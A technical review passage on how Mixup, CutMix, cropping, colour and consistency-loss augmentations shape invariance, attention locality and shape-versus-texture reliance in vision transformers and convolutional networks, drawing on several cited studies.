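Mixup and CutMix change a picture's label along with the picture, so the usual argument that augmentation teaches invariance doesn't apply to them. That argument assumes the label stays the same, as it does with RandAugment and 3-Augment, where a network does well if it gives the same answer before and after the change. If Mixup blends a faint teapot into a goldfinch picture, the target might become 70% goldfinch and 30% teapot, and a network that answers as it would for the clean goldfinch gets a worse loss than one that gives the teapot some probability. This matters in practice because DeiT mixes every batch, and removing both methods lowered DeiT-B's accuracy by six points.

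### The same loss with one label

There is a way to rewrite Mixup so that each picture has a single label again. Let $\ell(\tilde{x}, y)$ be the cross-entropy loss for the mixed picture $\tilde{x}$ and the target $y$. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the loss on a mixed label splits into two parts:

$$\ell(\tilde{x},\, \lambda y_a + (1-\lambda) y_b) = \lambda\, \ell(\tilde{x}, y_a) + (1-\lambda)\, \ell(\tilde{x}, y_b).$$

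Averaged over all pairs of pictures and all values of $\lambda$, the loss is twice the average of $\lambda\, \ell(\tilde{x}, y_a)$. The order of each pair is random and the Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution is symmetric about 1/2, so swapping $a$ with $b$ and $\lambda$ with $1-\lambda$ does not change the average. The swap also leaves the mixed picture unchanged and turns the second term of the loss, $(1-\lambda)\, \ell(\tilde{x}, y_b)$, into the first, so the two terms have the same average.

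The factor $2\lambda$ can move into the distribution. The density of Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) is proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$, and multiplying it by $2\lambda$ gives exactly the density of Beta($\alpha+1$, $\alpha$). So

$$\mathbb{E}_{\lambda \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)}\, \ell(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}) = \mathbb{E}_{\lambda \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha+1,\alpha)}\, \ell(\tilde{x}, y_a).$$

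Training on mixed labels gives the same average loss and gradient as training on the label of just one of the two pictures, with $\lambda$ drawn from a distribution that favors that picture and has mean $(\alpha+1)/(2\alpha+1)$.

| $\alpha$ | Average weight of the labelled picture | How often the labelled picture is the fainter one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 10% |
| 0.8 (Mixup in DeiT) | 0.69 | 23% |
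| 1.0 (CutMix in DeiT) | 0.67 | 25% |

The blog post *mixup* (2017) gives the one-label version as three changes to the training code. It ignores the second batch's labels, draws $\lambda$ from the lopsided distribution, and uses the first batch's labels unblended. This version matches ordinary mixup only on average, and each step is noisier because ordinary mixup already averages over the two possible labels.

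In this form, Mixup looks like any other augmentation. The goldfinch keeps its label, and the teapot laid over it acts as structured noise.

### Why the network can't ignore the distractor

Mixup does not train a network to be invariant to distractors, because nothing in a blended image marks which of the two source images is the distractor. If a blend of 70% goldfinch and 30% teapot is labeled "goldfinch" 70% of the time and "teapot" the other 30%, the best prediction gives the two categories those probabilities, which are the same as in the mixed label.

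On that blend, a network that answers 70% goldfinch and 30% teapot has a loss of 0.61. A network that answers 99% goldfinch and 1% teapot has a loss of 1.39, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by answering 50% each. With ordinary augmentation, the loss can reach zero as long as the object is still recognisable, but with Mixup at $\alpha = 0.8$ the average loss can't fall below about 0.47, even if the network identifies both pictures perfectly.

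Mixup rewards something closer to equivariance than invariance, since blending two images should blend the model's predictions in the same proportion. The one-label form is still useful because it shows how much of the labelled image typically remains and because theorists can analyse it like any other augmentation, but it doesn't mean that Mixup trains invariance.

With $\alpha = 0.8$, the larger of the two label weights averages 0.77, so a network trained almost entirely on mixed batches seldom learns to make very confident predictions. On unmixed test images, it will probably be less confident than its accuracy justifies.

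CutMix needs one more step in the derivation because swapping the two photographs no longer returns the same image. Pasting a teapot rectangle into a goldfinch photograph gives a different picture from pasting a goldfinch rectangle into a teapot photograph, even if the teapot photograph covers the same area in both. In the one-label version, the labelled photograph is therefore equally likely to be the background, with a rectangle missing, or the pasted rectangle. In both cases, its share of the area follows Beta($\alpha+1$, $\alpha$), with a mean of two-thirds at $\alpha = 1$.

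In practice, CutMix differs slightly from this because the code cuts off any part of the rectangle that extends past the image edge. When the rectangle's centre is placed uniformly at random, as in timm, the pasted area averages 32% of the picture instead of 50%. The labelled photograph is then the background about two-thirds of the time, and its average share falls a little, to 64%.

CutMix also weights labels by area, regardless of content. A teapot rectangle covering 30% of the frame can cover the whole bird, and the target is still 70% goldfinch although only foliage is left from the goldfinch image. Like crops that miss the object, this trains the model to associate foliage with the goldfinch label.

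### Binary cross-entropy

DeiT uses ordinary cross-entropy, so the derivation applies to it directly. DeiT III uses binary cross-entropy instead. For a category with target $t$ and predicted probability $p$, the loss is

$$-t \ln p - (1-t)\ln(1-p).$$

This loss is also linear in the target. If the code uses the soft targets, 0.7 for goldfinch and 0.3 for teapot, the equivalence still holds and the best predictions are again 0.7 and 0.3.

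But training code doesn't have to use the soft values. The timm loss function, in the copy of *binary_cross_entropy.py* on Hugging Face, has an optional threshold that turns soft targets into 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, the targets of 0.7 for goldfinch and 0.3 for teapot both become 1. The equivalence then fails, because the one-label form puts some downward pressure on the teapot's score, since the teapot is sometimes the distractor, and the thresholded loss puts none.

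Thresholding also creates two invariances that soft labels don't. A 50:50 blend and a 70:30 blend have the same target, so training rewards ignoring the proportions. It also rewards ignoring a second picture whose weight falls below the threshold, because that picture's target is 0. At a threshold of 0.2 and $\alpha = 0.8$, the second picture would fall below the threshold in 46% of Mixup pictures. With a threshold of zero it never would, and even a barely visible teapot would be labelled a teapot.

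Knowing that a recipe uses binary cross-entropy isn't enough to tell what its mixing methods train a network to predict. If DeiT III sets the target to 1 for every category in the mixture, its networks learn to predict both objects with full confidence, while DeiT's learn to predict their proportions. This would be another difference to consider when comparing what the two recipes' models are invariant to.

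### Features hidden and features diluted

*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a theory of why these augmentations help on clean photographs, based on two effects. Cropping, colour jitter and cutting out a patch remove some of an object's features. Mixup keeps all the features but dilutes them, and adds features from another picture. CutMix removes some of the object's features and also adds features from another picture.

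In their model of the data, each category has two features, such as the nose and tail of an aircraft, and either is enough to identify it. Most pictures show both, and a few show only one. They prove that a three-layer convolutional network with ordinary training learns only one feature per category and practically neglects the other. Intuitively, once the network can classify nearly every training picture by the nose, the loss is too small to make it learn the tail. If an augmentation sometimes weakens one feature, the network learns both. The two networks do equally well on pictures of the whole aircraft, but only the one trained with the augmentation can classify pictures that show just the feature the other neglects.

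They argue that mixing dilutes an object's features with those of another image, which forces the network to learn features that stand out against noise. In their set-up, the augmented image keeps the label of one original. This may look like a simplification for Mixup, but the derivation above shows that it is harmless as long as the mixing weight is skewed toward that original.

The theory concerns robustness more than invariance. A network that has learned both nose and tail will probably give an aircraft a higher score when both are visible, so its output changes when CutMix covers the tail, even though the predicted class stays the same. The theory's setting is also very different from a ViT trained on ImageNet. The network has no attention, the proof needs a very large number of categories, and the theory assumes that each category has two cleanly separated features, which is supported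 mainly by heat maps from a ResNet-50 on aircraft images.

### A measurement on embeddings

In *Exploring Data Augmentations on Self-/Semi-/Fully- Supervised Pre-trained Models*, Mo, Sun and Li (2023) tried to measure invariance under mixing. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, using the self-supervised method MoCo v2. They then added one of four augmentations. Their invariance score is the similarity between the embeddings of an augmented view and the original, scaled so that identical embeddings score 1. They measured accuracy with a linear classifier on the frozen features.

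| Added augmentation | Invariance score | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 81.7% |
| Mixup | 0.69 | 84.1% |
| Cutout (blanks a square) | 0.67 | 82.6% |
| CutMix | 0.61 | 83.5% |
| Random erasing | 0.59 | 81.0% |

The paper concludes that masking parts of a picture lowers the invariance of the embedding and that Mixup lowers it only slightly. This ordering is plausible, but the scores don't come from a common test. Each network appears to be tested on views made with its own augmentation, and a view with a quarter of the picture missing is further from the original than a lightly blended one. There is also no baseline for unrelated pictures, so a network whose embeddings all lie in a narrow cone would look invariant just because they are all similar.

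Another result makes the scores harder to trust. Mo and colleagues trained further models with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 100% of the labels. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 84.9%, but every model had an invariance score of exactly 0.72, which they take to mean that labels don't affect invariance. However, six separately trained networks would normally differ at least in the second decimal place. Mo and colleagues explain that only the augmented views enter the score, which suggests that the score describes the views more than the networks. Their companion "diversity" score is also a problem, because the formula as printed goes up when the views become more alike.

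Invariance still has no simple link to accuracy in these results. The unaugmented baseline had the highest invariance score but the second-lowest accuracy, and CutMix was more accurate than cutout despite a lower invariance score. Mo and colleagues list the absence of transformers as a limitation, so the best evidence for ViTs comes from examining attention instead.

### CutMix and local attention

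*Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, from May 2026, measured how far apart the patches are that attend to each other. For one attention head, the mean attention distance is

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_{ij}\,\delta(i,j),$$

where $N$ is the number of patches, $a_{ij}$ is the weight patch $i$ gives to patch $j$, and $\delta(i,j)$ is the distance between them divided by the diagonal of the grid. The class token has no position, so the calculation leaves it out. A head in which every patch attends only to itself scores 0. On the 8 × 8 grid in this experiment, a step to the neighbouring patch counts as 0.10, and a head that spreads its attention evenly over the whole picture scores about 0.42.

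*Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* reports results for a small ViT trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 with all eight combinations of AutoAugment, CutMix and label smoothing, on top of random crops and flips. The network had 8 layers with 8 heads each and 2.4 million parameters. CutMix used $\alpha = 1$ and was applied to 60% of batches. The third column gives the score of the most local head in the network.

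| Added to crop and flip | Test accuracy | Lowest MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 0.316 |
| Label smoothing | 49.2% | 0.315 |
| AutoAugment | 55.2% | 0.254 |
| AutoAugment + label smoothing | 55.6% | 0.210 |
| CutMix | 55.1% | 0.021 |
| CutMix + label smoothing | 55.1% | 0.024 |
| CutMix + AutoAugment | 60.3% | 0.009 |
| All three | 63.4% | 0.008 |

Every network trained with CutMix had a head at 0.024 or below, and no network trained without it had one below 0.210. CutMix alone and AutoAugment alone gave almost the same accuracy, but only CutMix produced local attention. Using both raised accuracy by nearly the sum of their separate gains, which fits the idea that they help in different ways.

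The proposed mechanism is that CutMix forces the network to classify from parts of a picture, so early layers learn to use small neighbourhoods. A score of 0.008 corresponds to an average distance of 0.08 patch widths. Since the nearest other patch is a full width away, at least 92% of that head's attention must stay on the patch itself, which is narrower than even a small neighbourhood. Such a head hardly resembles a convolutional filter, which combines neighbours, but it makes sense under CutMix, where a neighbouring patch may come from a different photograph. The head's output barely depends on the rest of the picture, so it is nearly invariant to a rectangle pasted there. This is an invariance of one early head, though, and later layers in the same network attend globally.

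As the paper acknowledges, the finding comes from one training run per condition on one very small model. The paper's claim that AutoAugment has no independent effect on locality is too strong. Adding AutoAugment modestly lowered the score in all four comparisons, and one seed per condition isn't enough to tell whether the drop is noise. The clear split between networks with and without CutMix also holds only on CIFAR-100. With all three components, the most local head scored 0.199 on CIFAR-10, about the same as the best CIFAR-100 network trained without CutMix, and 0.244 on Tiny-ImageNet.

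Training length could also be a confounder. Each run stopped after validation accuracy failed to improve for 20 epochs on CIFAR or 30 on Tiny-ImageNet, so the conditions probably trained for different lengths of time, and the experiment didn't track when local heads appear. The paper cites earlier work in which large ViTs developed local early heads after pretraining on JFT-300M but not on ImageNet-1k alone. Whether CutMix would change that for a ViT-B or ViT-L on ImageNet is still an open question, and the one that matters for recipes like DeiT's. The next section, on feature reliance, covers how CutMix, Mixup and RandAugment affect the spatial frequencies a network uses.

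### Missing patches

If CutMix trains a network to work from parts of a picture, the network should still classify pictures well when patches are missing, as DeiT does. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) set randomly chosen patches of ImageNet validation pictures to zero. With half the patches gone, DeiT-S still classified 70% of the pictures correctly, while ResNet-50, a network of about the same size, got 0.1% right, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. With 90% of patches gone, DeiT-B got 37% right.

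They also measured the correlation between a network's final features for the whole image and for the occluded copy, a measurement closer to invariance. For the transformers, those features are the class token.

| Network | 25% of patches missing | 50% missing | 75% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| ViT-L | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

DeiT-B's class token is quite stable under moderate occlusion and much less stable when three-quarters of the picture is missing, although the model often still classifies the picture correctly. Without a baseline correlation for unrelated pictures, the size of the gap between ViTs and ResNet-50 is hard to judge.

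CutMix and random erasing may explain some of the tolerance to missing squares, since both replace part of each picture they touch, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. The ViT-L result suggests they don't explain all of it, because the published recipe for the original ViT family used neither, yet ViT-L's class token is about as stable as DeiT-B's. The test also suits transformers. The missing squares line up with the patch grid, so a ViT receives some blank tokens and some intact ones, whereas ResNet-50's convolutional filters run across the edges of every blank square and respond to contours that no photograph contains. Attention over patches probably supplies much of the tolerance, and the recipe adds an unknown amount. Training DeiT-S with and without CutMix and repeating the test would show how much CutMix contributes.

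### Mixup and the variance of the input

Mixup has a side effect of its own on ViTs. If two pictures are unrelated and have the same variance, blending them shrinks the variance of the pixel values by the factor

$$\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2,$$

which is 0.58 for a 70:30 blend and 0.5 for an even one. Averaged over the Beta distribution it equals $(\alpha+1)/(2\alpha+1)$, the same number as the average weight in the first table, so DeiT's Mixup leaves 69% of the variance. In plain terms, blended photographs look washed out. CutMix rearranges pixels without averaging them, and it leaves the variance as it was.

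*Configuring Data Augmentations to Reduce Variance Shift in Positional Embedding* argues that Mixup is a particular problem for ViTs because of how they handle position. The first layer of a ViT rescales the sum of each patch vector and its position vector. Blending images shrinks the patch vectors, so the position vectors make up more of the rescaled sum. Position therefore has more influence during training with Mixup than at test time, when images aren't blended. Convolutional networks don't have this problem because they have no position vectors.

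To test this, the paper trained ViTs on ImageNet-1k for 300 epochs with a recipe close to DeiT's.

| Mixing | ViT-S/16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| CutMix | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| CutMix and Mixup, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 78.1% | 79.4% |
| CutMix and Mixup, $\alpha = 0.4$ | 78.1% | 79.2% |

CutMix raises accuracy by about five points here, in line with DeiT's own ablation, and adding Mixup lowers it by 0.8 to 1.5 points. The paper attributes this drop to the variance shift, which is possible, but accuracy could also fall simply because the network gets less CutMix. The runs used timm, which by default splits batches evenly between the two methods, so turning Mixup on replaces half of the CutMix batches with weakly blended ones.

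Comparing the two Mixup settings gives a rough check on whether the variance shift hurts accuracy. Going from $\alpha = 0.2$ to $0.4$ cuts the remaining variance from 86% to 78%, so accuracy should fall further if the shift were the cause. ViT-B lost another 0.2 points but ViT-S gained 0.06, so there is no clear trend. Both settings are weaker than DeiT's 0.8. The variance calculation is correct, and it gives one possible reason why some recipes drop Mixup and keep CutMix, as DeiT III does on ImageNet-21k, but there is little evidence that the shift reduces accuracy much.

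### Mixing methods compared on ViTs

The most careful recent comparison is *TreemapMix* (Bassam, Garbers et al., 2026), which trained four compact ViTs on ImageNet-1k with a matched recipe of 110 epochs and three seeds per method. From smallest to largest, their timm names are Wee, Little, Medium and Betwixt. Standard deviations are mostly between 0.05 and 0.2 points.

| Training pictures | Wee | Little | Medium | Betwixt |
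|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 75.1% | 76.1% | 76.6% | 77.2% |
| Single-image augmentation | 77.9% | 79.4% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| Mixup | 76.2% | 78.6% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| CutMix | 76.1% | 79.1% | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 76.2% | 78.8% | 80.0% | 81.1% |

Both mixing methods do clearly worse than single-image augmentation on the smallest network and better on the largest. Training time also matters. After 320 epochs, Mixup and CutMix combined still trailed single-image augmentation on Wee (79.7% against 80.4%) but had moved ahead on Little (81.7% against 81.1%). This is how a strong regulariser behaves, helping networks that have the capacity and time to overfit and holding back those that don't. If mixing mainly taught some useful invariance, we would expect the smallest network to benefit too.

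CutMix alone beat the combination of CutMix and Mixup by 0.1 to 0.3 points on the three larger networks and matched it on the smallest. Adding Mixup also hurt performance in the variance-shift experiment, but by several times as much.

Bassam and colleagues also propose TreemapMix, which tiles several pictures into one frame without blending them. It has two kinds of target. One uses the tile areas as label probabilities, as CutMix does. The other rewards the network for ranking the categories in order of tile area, and weights each place in the ranking by the area of its tile. They justify the ranking on the grounds that area is a poor guide to content, since a large tile may be mostly background and a small one may hold the bird's head.

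The ranking targets gave the best accuracy on all four networks, from 78.0% on Wee to 81.7% on Betwixt, and beat the area targets by about half a point. The area targets gave by far the best calibration, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 1.0 to 2.3 percentage points, against 5.6 to 7.0 for ranking, 7.5 to 8.7 for Mixup and 3.6 to 4.5 for no augmentation. Mixup's poor calibration would be expected from a network that rarely trains on a clean picture, though the measure doesn't show whether confidence was too low or too high. TreemapMix often fills most of the frame with one tile, so its networks train on many nearly clean pictures, which may explain the good calibration better than the number of tiles does. The area version mixes four pictures and the ranking version six, so the half-point gain in accuracy isn't purely an effect of the labels.

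Bassam and colleagues then gave the trained Betwixt networks new composite pictures and compared the score for each category present with the area of its tile. The scores of the networks trained on ranking targets followed the order of the areas most closely. The loss rewarded this ordering, and these networks did not ignore the smaller pictures.

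## Reliance on shape, texture, colour and spatial frequency

A network can be invariant to small changes in a cue and still depend on that cue completely. Suppose a network classifies a bird as a goldfinch if its yellow is at least half as strong as in a normal photograph, and otherwise as a junco, a mostly grey bird. DeiT III's colour jitter multiplies saturation by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, so the yellow stays above the cut-off and the label doesn't change. This network would score near 1 on an invariance test with jittered photographs, but it would classify every goldfinch as a junco in greyscale copies.

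A network can also be sensitive to a cue without relying on it. The network that gave "goldfinch" 90% in colour and 60% in grey was sensitive to colour but lost no accuracy without it. Researchers therefore test reliance separately, by setting two cues against each other, removing one of them, or filtering a picture down to its coarse or fine detail.

### Shape against texture

Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced the best-known test in 2019. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with elephant skin. The pictures cover 16 broad categories. In 80 of them the two categories coincide, and the test leaves those out. If a network names the shape category in $n_s$ pictures and the texture category in $n_t$, then

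$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

Shape bias is the percentage of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that an ordinary ResNet-50 gave the shape answer for 11.7% of the pictures and the texture answer for 48.4%, so its shape bias is 19.5%. People mostly follow the shape, so researchers long took results like this to mean that convolutional networks rely on texture.

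That conclusion goes further than the test supports. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that the test measures which cue dominates when shape and texture disagree, not how much everyday recognition depends on either, and in ordinary photographs the two cues agree. A network that classifies by texture can also still encode shape. Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the frozen activations of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and these identified the shape in cue-conflict pictures with 77.9% accuracy and the texture with 65.6%.

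*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that a network may follow texture in these pictures because it stands out, even if texture is less useful on real photographs. The paper also objects that the test does not measure reliance on colour, and that the transferred "texture" carries colour and pieces of outline, so a texture answer may really be a colour or shape answer. Style transfer covers the whole frame, including the background, so a convolutional network that pools evidence over all positions receives far more texture than shape. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

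*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background texture around an object, while leaving its silhouette unchanged, raised shape bias consistently and substantially across 86 networks. Since the networks and shapes stayed the same, the usual score depends at least in part on how much texture the images contain.

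### The 2026 critique and its replacement

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to name both cues in the cue-conflict pictures, after showing them examples of each category. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. Many of the pictures are apparently poor examples of their intended textures, so it is hard to interpret a network's success or failure at following texture.

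Their second objection is that the ratio hides how often a network recognises either cue. A network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%, although the second recognises both cues far better. Their third objection is that the test considers only the 16 broad categories. If a network's first choice among all of ImageNet's categories is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", dropping "rabbit" from the list makes "cat" its answer. This counts as recognising a cat's shape, even though the network had not recognised it.

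Kim and colleagues propose a benchmark called REFINED-BIAS that shows each cue by itself. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognise by texture, such as strawberry. A shape picture contains only white contours on black. A texture picture consists of patches cut from the inside of the object and rearranged. The score for shape uses the rank $r_i$ of the correct label among all of the network's predictions for picture $i$:

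$$\text{shape sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}.$$

The correct label counts 1 if the network ranks it first, 1/2 if second, and 1/100 if hundredth. Texture sensitivity uses the same formula on the texture pictures, so a network can score high or low on both.

The two tests differ most for adversarial training. Kim and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained against strong adversarial perturbations with a plainly trained one. The adversarially trained network favoured shape over texture more often when the two conflicted, with a cue-conflict shape bias of 74% against 22%. But it was worse at recognising shapes as measured by shape sensitivity, scoring 0.43 against 0.56.

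Kim and colleagues validated the new benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, by checking that it showed a greater preference for shape in networks trained with strategies they already expected to increase it, including Mixup, CutMix and RandAugment. This is a reasonable check if their expectations are right, but it means that the benchmark can't also serve as independent evidence that these augmentations make networks prefer shape. The result also depends on the choice of categories. With categories that have no especially distinctive shape or texture, the effect of the mixing recipes was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.068).

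### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues remove or damage one kind of information in ordinary photographs, rather than putting cues in conflict, and measure how much accuracy remains as a share of the same network's accuracy on the originals. A network that keeps 95% of its accuracy when the pictures are made grey relies little on colour, at least in the sense that it can perform nearly as well without it.

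Their main experiment uses 800 ImageNet validation pictures, 50 from each of 16 broad categories, and four changes:

- To damage global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the pieces.
- To damage local shape, they do the same with a 6 × 6 grid. Each piece is then about 37 pixels wide, a little over two ViT patches, so the bird's beak may survive in one piece while its head does not.
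- To suppress texture, they apply a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but spares strong edges.
- To suppress colour, they convert the picture to greyscale.

They also measured how the changes affect the pictures, using fine local variation for texture and edge similarity for shape. The bilateral filter left 52% of the texture measure and 80% of the shape measure, so it is far from removing texture cleanly. Shuffling on a 6 × 6 grid left the texture measure at 100% and cut the shape measure to 18%.

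Under these conditions an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture and 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape and that the texture bias is a misreading. Their results support the first claim well for the pictures they used, but those pictures were easy. They chose the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and added others by hand in three categories. On all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the ordinary ResNet-50 kept only 62% of its accuracy without texture, averaged over categories, and 24% without local shape. Local shape still mattered more in 88% of the categories, but texture looks a good deal more important than in the selected set. Shuffling also breaks up patterns wider than 37 pixels, such as a zebra's stripes, so "local shape" may not be the right name for everything it destroys.

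The test changes can resemble the training augmentations, which is a more serious weakness for studying augmentation. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this, giving cutout and patch shuffling as their example. CutMix seems a closer match to patch shuffling, because its pictures also have straight seams where unrelated content meets. A network trained with CutMix may do well on shuffled pictures because it has learned to handle seams, and this would look like low reliance on local shape.

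Two of Burgert and colleagues' tests would overlap almost completely with 3-Augment, the augmentation used to train DeiT III. Their colour test converts pictures to greyscale, which 3-Augment does to a third of all training pictures. Their alternative texture test applies Gaussian blur with a radius of 2 pixels, the top of the range in 3-Augment. They did not test a DeiT III model, but one would probably keep most of its accuracy on both tests. That would show only that it can classify grey and blurred pictures after training on them, not that it had shifted its attention to shape, as Touvron and colleagues intended.

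One control experiment helps gauge how much of the effect comes from seams. Burgert and colleagues copied the thin lines along the edges of the shuffled pieces onto the unshuffled picture, which added the grid without moving any of the content.

| Network | 4 × 4 lines only | 4 × 4 shuffled | 8 × 8 lines only | 8 × 8 shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, plain training | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
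| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent convolutional network) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

With an 8 × 8 grid, lines alone reduce the plain ResNet-50's accuracy by nearly half, so much of its difficulty with shuffled pictures does not come from missing shape. But the modern recipe, which includes CutMix, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on shuffled pictures from 0.07 to 0.34 without making it noticeably more tolerant of the lines (0.55 against 0.54). Tolerance of seams therefore can't fully explain the improvement. Tolerance of displaced content, which CutMix could also teach, remains a possible explanation.

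Kim and colleagues object that this benchmark fails to show a shift towards shape in networks whose training was meant to produce one. The benchmark could be at fault, but it could equally be that the training didn't have the intended effect, and their comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Crops, colour distortion, noise and blur

Hermann and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that augmentation changes the cue-conflict score, though they tested only convolutional networks. The default random crops produced lower shape bias than a fixed centre crop in all four architectures they tried.

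| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crop | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Their explanation is that a small crop often cuts off part of the outline of a large central object, which makes the outline less reliable than the surface. For example, a crop from the middle of an elephant shows skin but no trunk. Consistent with this, increasing the minimum crop area raised ResNet-50's shape bias and lowered its accuracy. So the augmentation that improved accuracy most in these experiments also reduced shape bias on the cue-conflict measure.

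Augmentations that change a picture's appearance had the opposite effect. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with random crops and added one augmentation at a time, each to half of the training pictures. Colour distortion raised shape bias from 19.5% to 25.8%, Gaussian blur to 25.2% and Gaussian noise to 30.7%. Cutout raised it only to 21.4%, and random quarter turns left it almost unchanged at 19.4%. They then combined the effective augmentations, and each row of the next table includes the changes in the rows above it.

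| Change to training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + Gaussian blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| + Gaussian noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + each augmentation on 75% of pictures | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
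| + three times as many epochs | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Kim and colleagues' objection to the ratio applies less here, because the shape and texture answers add up to about 60% in both the first and last rows. The network did replace texture answers with shape answers. Colour distortion and blur did not reduce accuracy, but the later steps together reduced it by more than five points. Larger crops made the biggest single difference, which matters for ViTs because the DeiT and DeiT III recipes both keep the default small crops on ImageNet-1k. If ViTs behave like these convolutional networks, DeiT III's blur and greyscale favour shape while its small crops favour texture, and the combined effect is hard to predict without measuring it.

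Hermann and colleagues also separated the effect of augmentation from that of the training objective. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method, had a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for a comparable supervised network. But a supervised network with SimCLR's augmentations and training schedule reached 40.4%, with an ImageNet accuracy of 76.3% against 75.8%. The augmentations seem to explain the gain better than the objective does, although the last row of the table suggests that the long schedule may also have contributed.

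Attention alone doesn't appear to make a network rely on shape. In one comparison, a ResNet-50 with local attention in place of every convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the ordinary version. However, the modified network's attention covered only small neighbourhoods, while a ViT's attention spans the whole image.

### Shape bias in ViTs trained from scratch

Two studies from 2021 extend the cue-conflict test to ViTs. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) fine-tuned a ViT and a ResNet on augmented images. Shape bias rose by similar amounts in both, and the ViT lost less ImageNet accuracy. Both networks were already trained, so the results show that augmentation can shift shape bias during fine-tuning, but not how it affects a ViT trained from scratch.

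*How to augment your ViTs?* is more directly relevant. It trained ViT-S/16 and ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet-1k for 100 epochs, adding one augmentation at a time to mild crops (50% to 100% of the picture) and flips. The augmentations included further cropping, colour jitter, translation, RandAugment, AugMix and StyleAug, a new method that blends each training picture about half and half with a copy repainted in the style of another picture from the batch. It tested each augmentation with the ordinary classification loss alone and with an added consistency loss.

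The consistency loss is the term missing from the DeiT recipes. The network receives the original picture and two augmented copies and produces three sets of class probabilities, $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. With $M$ for their average, the extra term is

$$\frac{1}{3}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,M) + \mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,M) + \mathrm{KL}(p_2\,\|\,M)\bigr],$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero only when all three agree, and the training multiplies it by 12 before adding it to the classification loss. Invariance of the output is then part of the objective.

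The consistency loss substantially raised the shape bias of ViT-S with every augmentation, including plain cropping. It also raised shape bias in ResNet-50, but less uniformly. StyleAug gave the highest shape bias in both architectures, and ResNet-50 had much lower shape bias than ViT-S throughout.

The StyleAug result is the least informative because StyleAug's training pictures resemble the cue-conflict test pictures. Both are made by style transfer, and StyleAug keeps the label of the picture that supplied the shape. The consistency loss also helped with plain crops, which don't resemble the test in this way, so that gain is harder to dismiss. One possible explanation is that two crops of the same elephant match more reliably in shape than in surface detail, but the study didn't test this. Part of the gain could also come from training on more views, since the loss triples the number of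 versions of each picture in a step, although it also forced smaller batches (150 pictures against 400 for ViT-S).

The RandAugment in this study also differs slightly from DeiT's. The researchers removed every operation that resembled the corruptions in one of their other tests, so the shape bias they measured is weak evidence about the effect of the full list of operations.

### Modern recipes on one architecture

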